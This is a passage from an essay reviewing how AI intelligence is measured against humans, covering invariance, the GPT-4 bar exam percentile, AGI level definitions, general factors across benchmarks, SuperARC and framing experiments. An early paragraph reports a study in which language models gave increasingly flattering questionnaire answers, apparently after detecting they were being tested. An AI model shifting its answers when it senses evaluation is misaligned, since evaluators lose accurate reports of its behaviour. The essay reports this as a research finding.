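Suppose, to simplify, that a person with ability w scores 10 + 5w on some test, while a machine with the same ability scores 20 + 5w because it has seen many similar puzzles. A score of 30 then means an ability of 4 for a person but only 2 for a machine. A five-point difference still means one unit of ability, whether between two people or two machines. This weaker property is called metric invariance. Each unit of ability adds the same number of points in both groups, but the starting points may differ. Metric invariance would be enough to measure progress from one model to the next, but not to compare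 a model with people. Lott himself advises readers to compare models on the same test and in the same format.

Researchers have tested measurement invariance mostly on personality questionnaires, with poor results. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises several of these studies. In 2023, Dorner and colleagues gave three language models the BFI-2, a standard questionnaire about five broad traits such as extraversion. The models tended to agree with every statement, including opposites such as being talkative and being quiet, which shifted their answers by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. In people, answers about the same trait correlate with each other and are largely independent of answers about other traits. The models' answers lacked this pattern, although the usual check of internal consistency sometimes gave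 good results.

Other researchers found that models refused to answer about 30 per cent of the items on standard human scales, and that translating an item changed scores by 5 to 20 per cent. Salecha and colleagues (2024) found that models' answers became up to 1.2 standard deviations more flattering as a questionnaire went on, apparently because the models had detected that they were being tested. The effect was stronger in more capable models, so it may not go away as models improve.

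These findings don't prove that IQ tests fail in the same way, because a puzzle has a correct answer that a model can't find by being agreeable. But *Position* (2025), a paper that urges researchers to develop separate tests for AI, argues that nobody may treat a machine's score as equivalent to a human one before checking for invariance. That seems right, since the burden of proof is on whoever claims that GPT-5.6 is more intelligent than 99 per cent of people. The differences of 48 and 72 points between text and pictures give some reason to doubt that the scores are equivalent. Checking would also be hard, because the usual methods need hundreds of test-takers who differ in ability. Seven runs of one model differ mostly by chance, and the number of models is limited, with many of them closely related.

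### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Exam percentiles have a further problem, even if the exam measures the same thing in people and machines. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 per cent of test takers. American law graduates sit this exam to qualify as lawyers. GPT-4 scored about 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, the version most states use. Half of the points come from multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks.

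In 2024 Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, asked which test takers OpenAI meant. The 90th percentile appeared to come from results of the February exam in Illinois. Most people sit the exam in July, just after law school, and many of those who take it in February have already failed once. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile in other groups:

| Reference population | Whole exam | Essays and writing tasks |
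|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February | about 90th | – |
| Illinois, July | below 69th | about 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's answers and its score are the same in every row, and only the people change. The effect of the repeaters is easy to reproduce. Take Martínez's estimate that GPT-4 beats 62 per cent of first-time candidates and suppose that it beats 98 per cent of repeaters. If a fifth of the candidates are repeaters, GPT-4 beats

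0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 98 ≈ 69 per cent

of them all. If seven-tenths are repeaters, it beats

0.3 × 62 + 0.7 × 98 ≈ 87 per cent

GPT-4 falls from the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 48th, about average, when the comparison includes only those who qualified as lawyers. Out of 100 first-time candidates, 62 score below GPT-4. If 27 of the 100 fail, all 27 come from that lower group, because GPT-4's score is well above the pass mark. That leaves 35 of the 73 who passed below GPT-4, or 48 per cent.

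Martínez also questioned the score itself. He reproduced the multiple-choice result, but thought the essay marks were unreliable because the graders hadn't followed the bar examiners' official procedure. Still, 298 points would be a comfortable pass in every state that uses the exam, and passing doesn't depend on how other candidates score. "GPT-4 passed the bar exam" was therefore a less impressive but sounder claim than "GPT-4 was in the top 10 per cent".

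### Definitions of general AI that use human norms

Some researchers have built human norms into the definition of artificial general intelligence. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rank systems by how they compare with skilled adults:

| Level | Required performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
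| Expert | at least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | better than all humans |

Each level applies either to a narrow task or to a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo, for example, was a Virtuoso at the narrow task of playing Go. Morris and colleagues gave the 2023 ChatGPT a general rating of Emerging, because it was Competent at short essays and simple programming but not at most other tasks. Rating level and breadth separately was an improvement on asking whether a machine "is" AGI.

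The levels have the same weakness as the bar exam claim, because the result depends on which people the model is compared with. "Levels of AGI" defines skilled adults as those who have the relevant skill, so a model's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. That group still ranges from ordinary adults to professional novelists. On the bar exam, GPT-4 would be an Expert among the February candidates and Competent among first-time candidates, and would just miss Competent among those who passed. A level means little until someone specifies which people count as skilled and tests enough of them. The top level is even harder to establish, since no sample can show that a system beats every human.

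In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a new framework that divides cognition into ten abilities, such as attention, memory and social cognition. It would compare a system's performance on each ability with that of a demographically representative sample of adults. That sample is easier to define than "skilled adults", but it sets a lower standard for tasks in which most people lack training. For example, a model could draft contracts better than 95 per cent of the sample and still be worse at it than almost any lawyer.

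Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, chose a single reference point. To count as AGI, a system must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They base their list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from the results of many human tests. It arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most of the major IQ tests now follow this theory. The definition leaves out smell, touch and movement, and gives each of ten remaining areas a tenth of the total:

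| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The separate rows are more informative than the total because they show that GPT-5 reached the maximum in mathematics, while neither model could store new long-term memories. A single IQ would hide this. The scores were still in use in November 2026, 15 months after GPT-5's release, when *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) took its figures for a leading model from them.

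GPT-5's total of 57 per cent isn't a percentile, so it doesn't mean that the model outperforms 57 per cent of adults. It also doesn't mean that 57 per cent of the work is done. The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models. At that pace it would reach 100 in early 2029, but the remaining points may be harder to get. Ten of them are for storing memories, where there had been no progress.

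The total also depends on how one divides the mind into abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing and retrieving memories as two areas, but a list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* uses, treats them as one. If that one ability is scored at 2, the average of GPT-5's two memory scores, the model has 55 points out of 90, or 61 per cent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the theory long predates its use to judge AI, which protects it from the suspicion that someone designed it to give a particular verdict. This defence doesn't cover the weights, which were chosen for judging AI.

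*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging. With an ordinary average, a high score in mathematics makes up for a complete lack of memory. In people a severe deficiency in one area usually causes serious problems in daily life, however good the others are. The paper therefore tries other kinds of average:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores in the ten areas as shares of the maximum, and p determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57 per cent. With p = ½ GPT-5 gets 49 per cent. As p approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, so a single zero makes the total 0. The theory of human abilities doesn't determine which p is correct. A total of 0 seems closest to the truth for a task that requires a worker to remember last week, but GPT-5's missing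 memory hardly matters for answering isolated questions.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also finds it unclear from the definition whether a system may rely on someone to prompt it, and which tools and memory aids it may use. A well-educated adult can keep a notebook, so it would be odd to forbid a model to store notes in a file. But if the file counts as memory, GPT-5's score of zero could rise without any change to the model. The paper treats it as an open question whether the adapted tests measure the same property in machines as in people. Decades of research on human abilities can't settle this, because all the test-takers were human.

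## Can people and machines be ranked on a single line?

An IQ score, a school level and a position on Yudkowsky's chart all give a mind one place on a line from less to more intelligent. The single-line model assumes that every mind, human or machine, has such a place, so for any two minds, either one is more intelligent or they are about equal. The model doesn't require the line to have units, or machines to move along it at any particular speed.

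In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against ranking people and machines on a single line. They describe the line's usual stages as "narrow" AI, then AGI at about the human level, then superintelligence. A chess program counts as narrow, even though it beats everyone at chess, because it can do nothing else. Even a forecast that intelligence will grow exponentially relies on the line, since the graph needs some quantity on its vertical axis.

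Their argument builds on the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider, who calls today's chatbots "savant systems" in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024). They draw on many subjects and, like dogs and octopuses, respond flexibly to new situations, so she counts them as general intelligences. But they can write ten pages in seconds, and they also invent facts in a way that healthy adults rarely do. She uses "strict AGI" for a machine that behaves like a normal human on mental tasks. To turn a chatbot into one, developers would have to repair its weaknesses. They would also have to make it worse at everything it does better than people, which they have no reason to do. Machines could therefore overtake us without resembling us, and people who expect a humanlike machine to come first might miss the change.

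Someone who believes in the single line can accept all of this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare it to hiking, where everyone who climbs to a summit has to pass the three-quarter mark, but hikers can take different paths. They then deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark, a claim Schneider doesn't clearly make.

### What is wrong with "human level"

They call human-level intelligence "a shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard". It shifts because people stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, as happened with chess. This is their weakest complaint, since a standard can change because people have learned something. Many people expected a machine that played champion chess to be good at much else. When it wasn't, they were right to stop using chess as a test of general ability.

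The human standard is arguably unprincipled because it favours whatever our species happens to do well. Humans learn languages easily, but they are slow at arithmetic, can hold only a few things in mind at once, and can't sense electric fields in water. Apes also seem to have general intelligence, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes aren't the standard. For many purposes, it makes sense to compare machines with humans. An employer who wants to know whether a machine can replace her staff has good reason to test it on their work. But the result applies only to that work, and someone with a different business would need a different test.

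Vagueness is the hardest problem. Any single score, such as GPT-5's total of 57 per cent, depends on the choice of tasks and how much each one counts. One scoring method, Model X, might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be another equally plausible method, Model Y, that gives a very different number.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and a machine take three tests, each with a maximum of 100 points:

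| | Science questions | Translation | Household chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| Ben | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| Machine | 95 | 90 | 10 |

Ana beats Ben on every test, so she has the higher total whatever the weights are. The machine can come first, second or last:

| Weights (science, translation, chores) | Ana | Ben | Machine | Machine's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 70 | 52 | 76 | first |
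| equal | 73 | 57 | 65 | second |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 80 | 66 | 43 | last |

If science and translation have equal weight, the machine ranks first when chores make up less than about 26 per cent of the total weight, and last when they make up more than about 40 per cent. A software company and a care home would reasonably choose different weights.

### Why one number works fairly well for people

Real people seldom differ as neatly as Ana and Ben, but small exceptions have little effect on the ranking. If Ben scored 95 on chores instead of 80, he would overtake Ana only if chores counted for more than four-fifths of the total. As long as people who do well on one task tend to do well on others, most reasonable weights will rank people in nearly the same order.

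The psychologist Charles Spearman found this tendency, which g summarises, in 1904. A correlation of 1 means that the scores on two tests rise exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. If every pair of k tests has the same positive correlation r, the single best summary of the scores, called the first factor, captures this share of the differences between people:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

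With ten tests and a correlation of 0.45, the share is about 50 per cent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40 to 60 per cent as the usual range for human tests. It also cites a study in which the general factors from independently assembled sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95. So for people, Model X and Model Y agree closely, at least if both consist of the usual kinds of mental test.

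Chilson and Schwitzgebel underrate this evidence. They rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who divided intelligence into several separate kinds, and mention "poor correlations" among human intellectual skills. Gardner included musical and bodily skill, which most IQ tests leave out and which may well have lower correlations with other abilities. But the correlations between the abilities psychologists usually test are among the most stable findings in the field.

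The cause of these correlations is less certain. Spearman suspected a single "mental energy". In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, showed that the correlations would also arise if each test drew on a sample of many small mental processes and the samples overlapped. Either explanation justifies ranking people by a total score, but neither has to hold for a machine with different processes. A person who multiplies quickly is usually good at other mental tasks too, but a calculator can't do those tasks.

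### Silly mistakes and high scores

Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest replacing the scale with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. Familiar intelligence resembles ours, and it comes in degrees. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than that of an octopus, which evolved in a very different environment. A mind is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if it also works in the same way. Strange intelligence, such as AI, combines abilities far above ours with failures that few humans would share. The blog post *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023) described Chilson's unpublished work on the idea.

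A program can be both better and worse than people within one skill. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a program that normally beats professionals. He slowly surrounded a large group of its stones while also playing in other parts of the board, and the program failed to respond until it was too late. Most human players good enough to beat professionals would have noticed the threat.

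The program played better than nearly everyone in ordinary games, so the mistake revealed a gap in its ability but did not disprove the rest of it. If tasks had the single order of difficulty that Wang's argument needs, a mistake like this would place the program far below any competent amateur.

Image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, have similar gaps. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a classifier that had labelled it correctly now gets it badly wrong. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a new classifier only on altered pictures, with labels that looked wrong to people, and it could still recognise many ordinary pictures. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about the categories that people can't see. This undercuts the conclusion some critics had drawn from such mistakes, that classifiers had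 never learned the categories. People make strange mistakes too, such as falling for optical illusions, but they don't take this as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

A silly mistake still matters to anyone who needs the task done. If a program confuses two drugs, a hospital can't excuse the error just because the program is brilliant at chemistry. If a system fails at many unrelated things, the failures together count against its general ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny only that a single failure, or a few of the same kind, is enough to determine that ability.

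They apply the same rule to success. The link between IQ scores and other abilities comes from studies of people, so a machine's other abilities have to be tested separately. By this rule, neither LeCun's learner drivers nor Musk's theorem could show whether machines were more intelligent than people.

### AI models also have a common factor

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, which is a serious objection to the view that machines' strengths and weaknesses are unrelated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between their rankings of models. For benchmarks in different categories, the median was still 0.68.

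In three factor studies, too, a general factor accounted for more of the variation among language models than it usually does among people. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 12 tests and put the figure at 65.6 per cent. Krakauer puts their sample at 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 per cent.

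The studies disagree on whether one factor is enough. Ilić and Gignac's statistical model fitted well only after they added a second, weaker factor for knowledge, reading and writing. "Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks" finds up to three factors larger than chance would produce. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, an earlier study by Burnell and colleagues also found three, which they named reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a borderline second factor, named after Anthropic's Claude models. This factor seemed to favour agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions, over vision and mathematics.

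Part of the general factor simply reflects progress. Among children aged 6 to 16, height and vocabulary correlate strongly, because older children are taller and know more words. Similarly, newer AI models tend to be better than older ones at everything. Krakauer took 19 models with scores on five benchmarks and found a first factor of 90 per cent. When he removed the average improvement over time, it fell to 77 per cent. The average correlation was then 0.71, and the formula above gives the same figure:

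(1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5 ≈ 77 per cent

So most of the pattern remains among models of the same age. Krakauer gives other reasons for caution. Models learn from much the same text, and companies work to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks, whereas the people in a sample were not designed to pass the test.

He also thinks the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models released since September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. With so few models in the later group, this is weak evidence at most.

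After removing the general factor, he also found that seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24. He took this as a sign of hidden specialisation, but it is weak evidence. If five benchmarks contribute about equally to a factor, subtracting it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to nearly zero. Some must then be negative whenever others are positive, and the average correlation will be around −0.25 even if no model specialises in anything. It is more informative that competition mathematics still correlated positively with hard science questions, and school arithmetic with programming.

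### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one factor explains most of the differences between models, a single number should predict much of their performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind Epoch's index. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predict the score with

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

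Here α determines how steeply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty to 0 and α to 1 for WinoGrande, a benchmark that tests everyday reasoning with short sentences. GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83 and 93 per cent.

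The method uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and no model needs to have taken every test. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, its predictions accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in scores on average, partly because it had estimated the models' capabilities from those same scores. Better evidence for the method is that estimated capability also accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

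Ho and colleagues write that it is "of course not the case" that one number cleanly captures what a model can do. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark but worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The scale also has an arbitrary zero and unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the scale to IQ, because modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps. Epoch AI itself calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and converts it back into expected benchmark scores.

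This evidence weakens the argument about Model X and Model Y when the question is which of two language models is better. GPT-5 will score higher than GPT-4 on most reasonable sets of benchmarks. But the benchmarks also have to measure different abilities. "A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities" treats the high correlations as a limitation, because ten tests that measure much the same thing reveal little about other abilities. Few widely used benchmarks test whether a model can calm a crying child or find a leak under a sink.

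Ranking models against each other also doesn't rank them against people. Suppose a newer machine scores 98, 95 and 20 on the three tests that Ana and Ben took. It beats the older machine on every test, just as Ana beats Ben, so the order within each pair is the same whatever the weights. But whether the newer machine ranks above Ana depends on the weights. It ranks above her if chores count for less than about 31 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the older machine.

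Epoch's formula has the same difficulty if one adds people to it. In an invented example with two benchmarks, both with α = 1, ordinary adults score 95 per cent on visual puzzles and GPT-5 scores 50, while on science questions the adults score 30 per cent and GPT-5 scores 90. Based on the puzzles, people would be about three units above GPT-5, and based on the science questions, about three units below. Averaging the two positions puts people roughly level with GPT-5, so the formula predicts that they will score about 50 per cent on the puzzles and 90 on the questions, far from their actual scores of 95 and 30. Researchers can norm a capability scale on people, but a single position for "humans" will hide such differences.

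Using a single line isn't a problem if machines beat people at everything. A machine with 99 points on all three tests would rank above Ana whatever the weights were, so the case against the single line doesn't rule out superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it much more likely that some human strengths will remain, because our brains and AI systems work so differently. This forecast doesn't follow from the argument about weights.

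### A test without human reference points

One could measure machines against a mathematical ideal instead of asking which human abilities should count. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Communications*, presents such a test. The project's leader, Hector Zenil of King's College London, says in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that he wanted to check companies' claims of PhD-level intelligence without using humans as the model. He defines superintelligence as a flawless ability to abstract the key features of data and to predict whatever can be predicted.

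The ideal comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. A program that prints "01" a million times can be very short, but one that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to list them all. A short program can also continue the sequence, so someone who finds it can predict what comes next. Zenil compares this to science, in which a few laws replace long tables of past planetary positions.

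No procedure can find the shortest program for every sequence, so Zenil's team estimates complexity by running a huge number of small programs and counting how often they output each short sequence. For longer sequences, the team combines the estimates for their pieces.

In the main test, language models received 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and had to give a formula for each. A correct answer could copy the sequence, list the positions of the ones, or do neither, which the team considered the most valuable kind. The score is

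φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁ is the share of answers that are correct without copying or listing, ρ₂ the share that list positions, and ρ₃ the share that copy. Each δ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well those answers compress the sequences.

GPT-4.5 scored highest of the language models, with 0.042 out of 1. It got all 100 sequences right, but always by listing positions. Several models only copied the sequences and scored about 0.008. GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 got every sequence wrong and scored 0. Zenil takes the decline as evidence that companies have weakened newer models' deeper abilities by tuning them to human-centred tests.

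The team's own method ranks first with a perfect score of 1.000. The paper says the method "would achieve" this score and excels "by design". The same method also supplies the measure of compression, so it gets a perfect score largely by definition.

The weights of 1, 1/10 and 1/100 are also the team's choice. There is a reason for them, since a copy can't predict the next digit, but they affect the order. The paper gives an earlier version of the formula without them, under which GPT-4.5 would score 0.42 and models that only copied, such as the Gemini version in the same table, would score 0.76. So the problem of Model X and Model Y remains even without a human reference point.

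The weights also make the decline in newer models harder to interpret. A model that attempts a real formula and fails scores lower than one that copies the question. If newer models attempt more and copy less, their scores could fall from 0.008 to 0 without any loss of ability. For a sequence with no pattern, copying is nearly the best possible answer, so the theory does not justify penalising it there.

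Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also tested the models on 90 sequences of ordinary whole numbers, and the models did considerably better. They left these results out of the main score because they thought the models had memorised familiar sequences and their formulas. That is plausible, but the better results could also mean that the models reason better about numbers than about strings of zeros and ones, and leaving out the easier sequences makes the models look weaker.

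The paper acknowledges that a system could excel at the test while lacking common sense and social intelligence. A low score may be just as narrow a measure of ability. The Nautilus interview mentions Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur who had recently used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old mathematical problem. Zenil responds that such systems are no longer pure language models, because they work with programs that follow explicit logical rules.

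Nobody reports how people would do on the 100 sequences. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say that humans could in principle solve such tasks, but don't necessarily expect them to do well. GPT-4.5's score of 0.042 is far from the mathematical ideal, but it could be below, level with or above an ordinary adult's.

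## Do human comparisons change what people believe about AI?

Critics of the way people talk about AI usually assume that the choice of reference point affects what people believe. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to describing programs with words for human abilities, such as "read" and "understand". Engineers may use the words as shorthand, but she thinks they can mislead the public and unconsciously shape how experts see their own systems. One of her examples is a headline announcing that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The programs had done well on benchmarks, but many such benchmarks can be passed with statistical shortcuts.

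Experiments can test whether such comparisons change people's minds. Psychologists had studied how comparisons affect judgement for decades before anyone asked about AI, and their theories don't all predict the same result.

### Anchoring, contrast and range

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Each person first watched a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw a 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw a 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with Africa. This effect, in which a previously considered value pulls a later estimate towards it, is called anchoring. If it applies to AI, someone who has just considered whether a model is as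 clever as Einstein will rate the model higher than someone who has considered whether it is as clever as a toddler.

A contrast effect does the opposite, pushing judgments away from the reference point. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water, and a model might similarly seem dim next to Einstein but brilliant next to a toddler. Anchoring or contrast could explain almost any result, so the theories are useful only with some idea of when each applies. As a rough rule, anchoring is typical when people estimate a quantity, such as a percentage or a price, and contrast is typical when they choose a description, such as "large" or "very intelligent".

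The psychologist Allen Parducci gave a more exact account of contrast in 1965 with his range-frequency theory. He proposed that people judge a thing against the whole set of cases they have in mind, and that two features of the set matter. One is the range, which gives the value

R = (x − min) / (max − min)

where x is the thing's position and min and max are the ends of the set. The other is frequency, or how many of the cases rank below the thing:

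F = (rank − 1) / (N − 1)

Here the lowest case has rank 1 and N is the number of cases. The judgement is a weighted average of the two:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

Researchers often find that w is around one half.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has five minds in view at 0, 20, 80, 90 and 100, and that the one at 90 is a machine. Its range value is 0.9. If the top of the scale moves to 1,000, the range value falls to 0.09, though the machine is exactly as able as before. The judgement falls less, because the machine still outranks the same three minds:

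| Scale | R | F | J, if w = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top at 100, five minds | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Top at 1,000, the same five minds | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Top at 1,000, with a sixth mind there | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The middle row is closest to Yudkowsky's own chart, whose line continues past Einstein without naming anyone else. The theory predicts that a reader who takes the end of the line as the top of the scale will rate the same machine about half as high as a reader of the everyday chart does, but this is not a finding about AI.

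Even if the prediction is right, the reader's beliefs may not have changed. A man of 1.85 metres looks short in a basketball team, but people don't change their beliefs about his height. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argued in 2012 that in much of what psychologists call anchoring, the anchor changes how people use the scale while their idea of the thing they are rating stays the same. Someone who rates a machine at 0.42 instead of 0.83 may still expect it to write the same contracts and make the same mistakes. To find out whether beliefs have changed, an experimenter has to ask about something other than the machine's position on the scale.

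### The toddler that books flights

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people the same assistant under different descriptions. In their first study, 140 Americans planned a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris by chatting with what they thought was an AI. The replies actually came from one of five customer-support workers, who used a fixed database of flights and hotels and didn't know which description the participant had read. The researchers excluded another 13 people who suspected that the AI was human.

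Participants read that the bot was "modeled after" a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a trained professional travel assistant or a shrewd travel executive. A fifth group read no comparison. Other people had already rated the descriptions, and thought that the toddler and the teenager suggested low competence and the other two high competence. Two more studies used the same 5-point scales, and the third of them, with 80 new people, asked only whether they would try such a system, without letting them use it:

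| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to try it, from the description alone (third study) | 1.50 | 2.95 |
| Expected usability, before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to go on using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

Labels that suggested high competence attracted people to the assistant before they used it, but people were more satisfied afterwards if the label had suggested low competence. The kinds of words used in the chat logs did not differ significantly, so the service seems to have been much the same for everyone. Khadpe and colleagues explain the ratings by contrast. In their account, people judged the assistant by how far it exceeded their expectations, and the low expectations set by a label like "toddler" were easy to exceed.

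But they go too far in concluding that people will view a system negatively if it projects high competence, no matter how good it is. People in the high-competence group were also pleasantly surprised, though less so. Their usability ratings rose from 3.10 to 3.58 with use and ended above the middle of the scale.

Contrast didn't explain all the results either. The toddler and the professional had been rated as warmer than the teenager and the executive, and people were more willing to cooperate with the warmer pair (4.23 against 3.85) and had longer conversations with them (101 words against 82). Here people seem to have seen roughly what they expected, which psychologists call assimilation and which resembles anchoring more than contrast.

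The second study, with 120 people, tested how the effect varies with the label. Five groups of about 20 people each saw the label toddler, middle schooler, young student, recent graduate or trained professional, and a sixth group again had no label. Willingness to keep using the assistant was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for the young student, 3.45 for the recent graduate and 3.35 for the professional. The toddler's score was significantly higher than those three, but no other two labels differed reliably. The study is therefore mostly evidence about the toddler label. It doesn't show that calling a system a student instead of a professional makes any difference, which is closer to the choice companies face. With groups this small, the gap of 1.07 between toddler and professional could be anything from about 0.4 to 1.8, judging by the spread of the ratings.

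It is also hard to know how seriously people took the comparison of AI to a toddler that books flights, because they may have liked it mainly as a joke.

Khadpe and colleagues also collected the descriptions that companies had given to five well-known chatbots. Raters placed the competence these descriptions suggested between that of the recent graduate and the trained professional. One of the chatbots, Mitsuku, had the slogan "the world's best conversational chatbot". The experiments imply that such descriptions attract new users and then disappoint some of them. Calling a chatbot a "PhD-level expert" may have the same effect if it miscounts the b's in "blueberry". But the participants talked to the assistant for 20 minutes at most, and the experiments didn't test whether the disappointed ones would have stopped using it.

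### Gods, companions and experts

*Great Chain of Agents* (Jung, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) used reference points well outside the human range. A chatbot guided 341 paid online workers through a dull job, either sorting pictures of birds by beak shape or looking up the birds' classification on Wikipedia. The chatbot appeared as God, a trained professional, a dog, an avocado or a book, or had no character. The scripts matched the characters, so the dog began with "Woof woof" and God introduced himself as "the lord thy god".

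The workers trusted all six versions about equally, and their accuracy and speed didn't differ significantly, but their experience of the work did. They found the dog more engaging than the book, and enjoyed the work less with the book than with the dog, the professional or no character. They found the chatbot harder to use and the work more demanding with God than with no character. On a 100-point scale of mental workload, they rated the picture task 38 with God and 23 with no character. Jung and colleagues suggest that God raised expectations that a simple chatbot couldn't meet, which would be another contrast effect, and that workers disliked taking orders from him.

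This study can't show whether competence labels matter, because Jung and colleagues tried to choose characters of similar warmth and competence. The characters matched only roughly. Raters gave a book 5.45 out of 7 for competence and an avocado 4.64. The dog and the professional came from earlier research, and God was not rated.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from November 2024 in which Americans without expertise in AI watched one of three videos, each about five minutes long. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text, another presented them as tools for various tasks, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. A fourth group watched no video. All 470 participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to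 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things and feeling tired.

Viewers of the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Their ratings were about half a point higher for cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but no higher for bodily ones such as tiredness. The overall difference remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what it said. Nine months later, 604 new participants showed the same effect.

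People trusted the models' answers most after watching the tool video (4.77) and least after watching the companion video (4.31). This makes sense if people expect a tool to work but think of a companion as someone with feelings and opinions.

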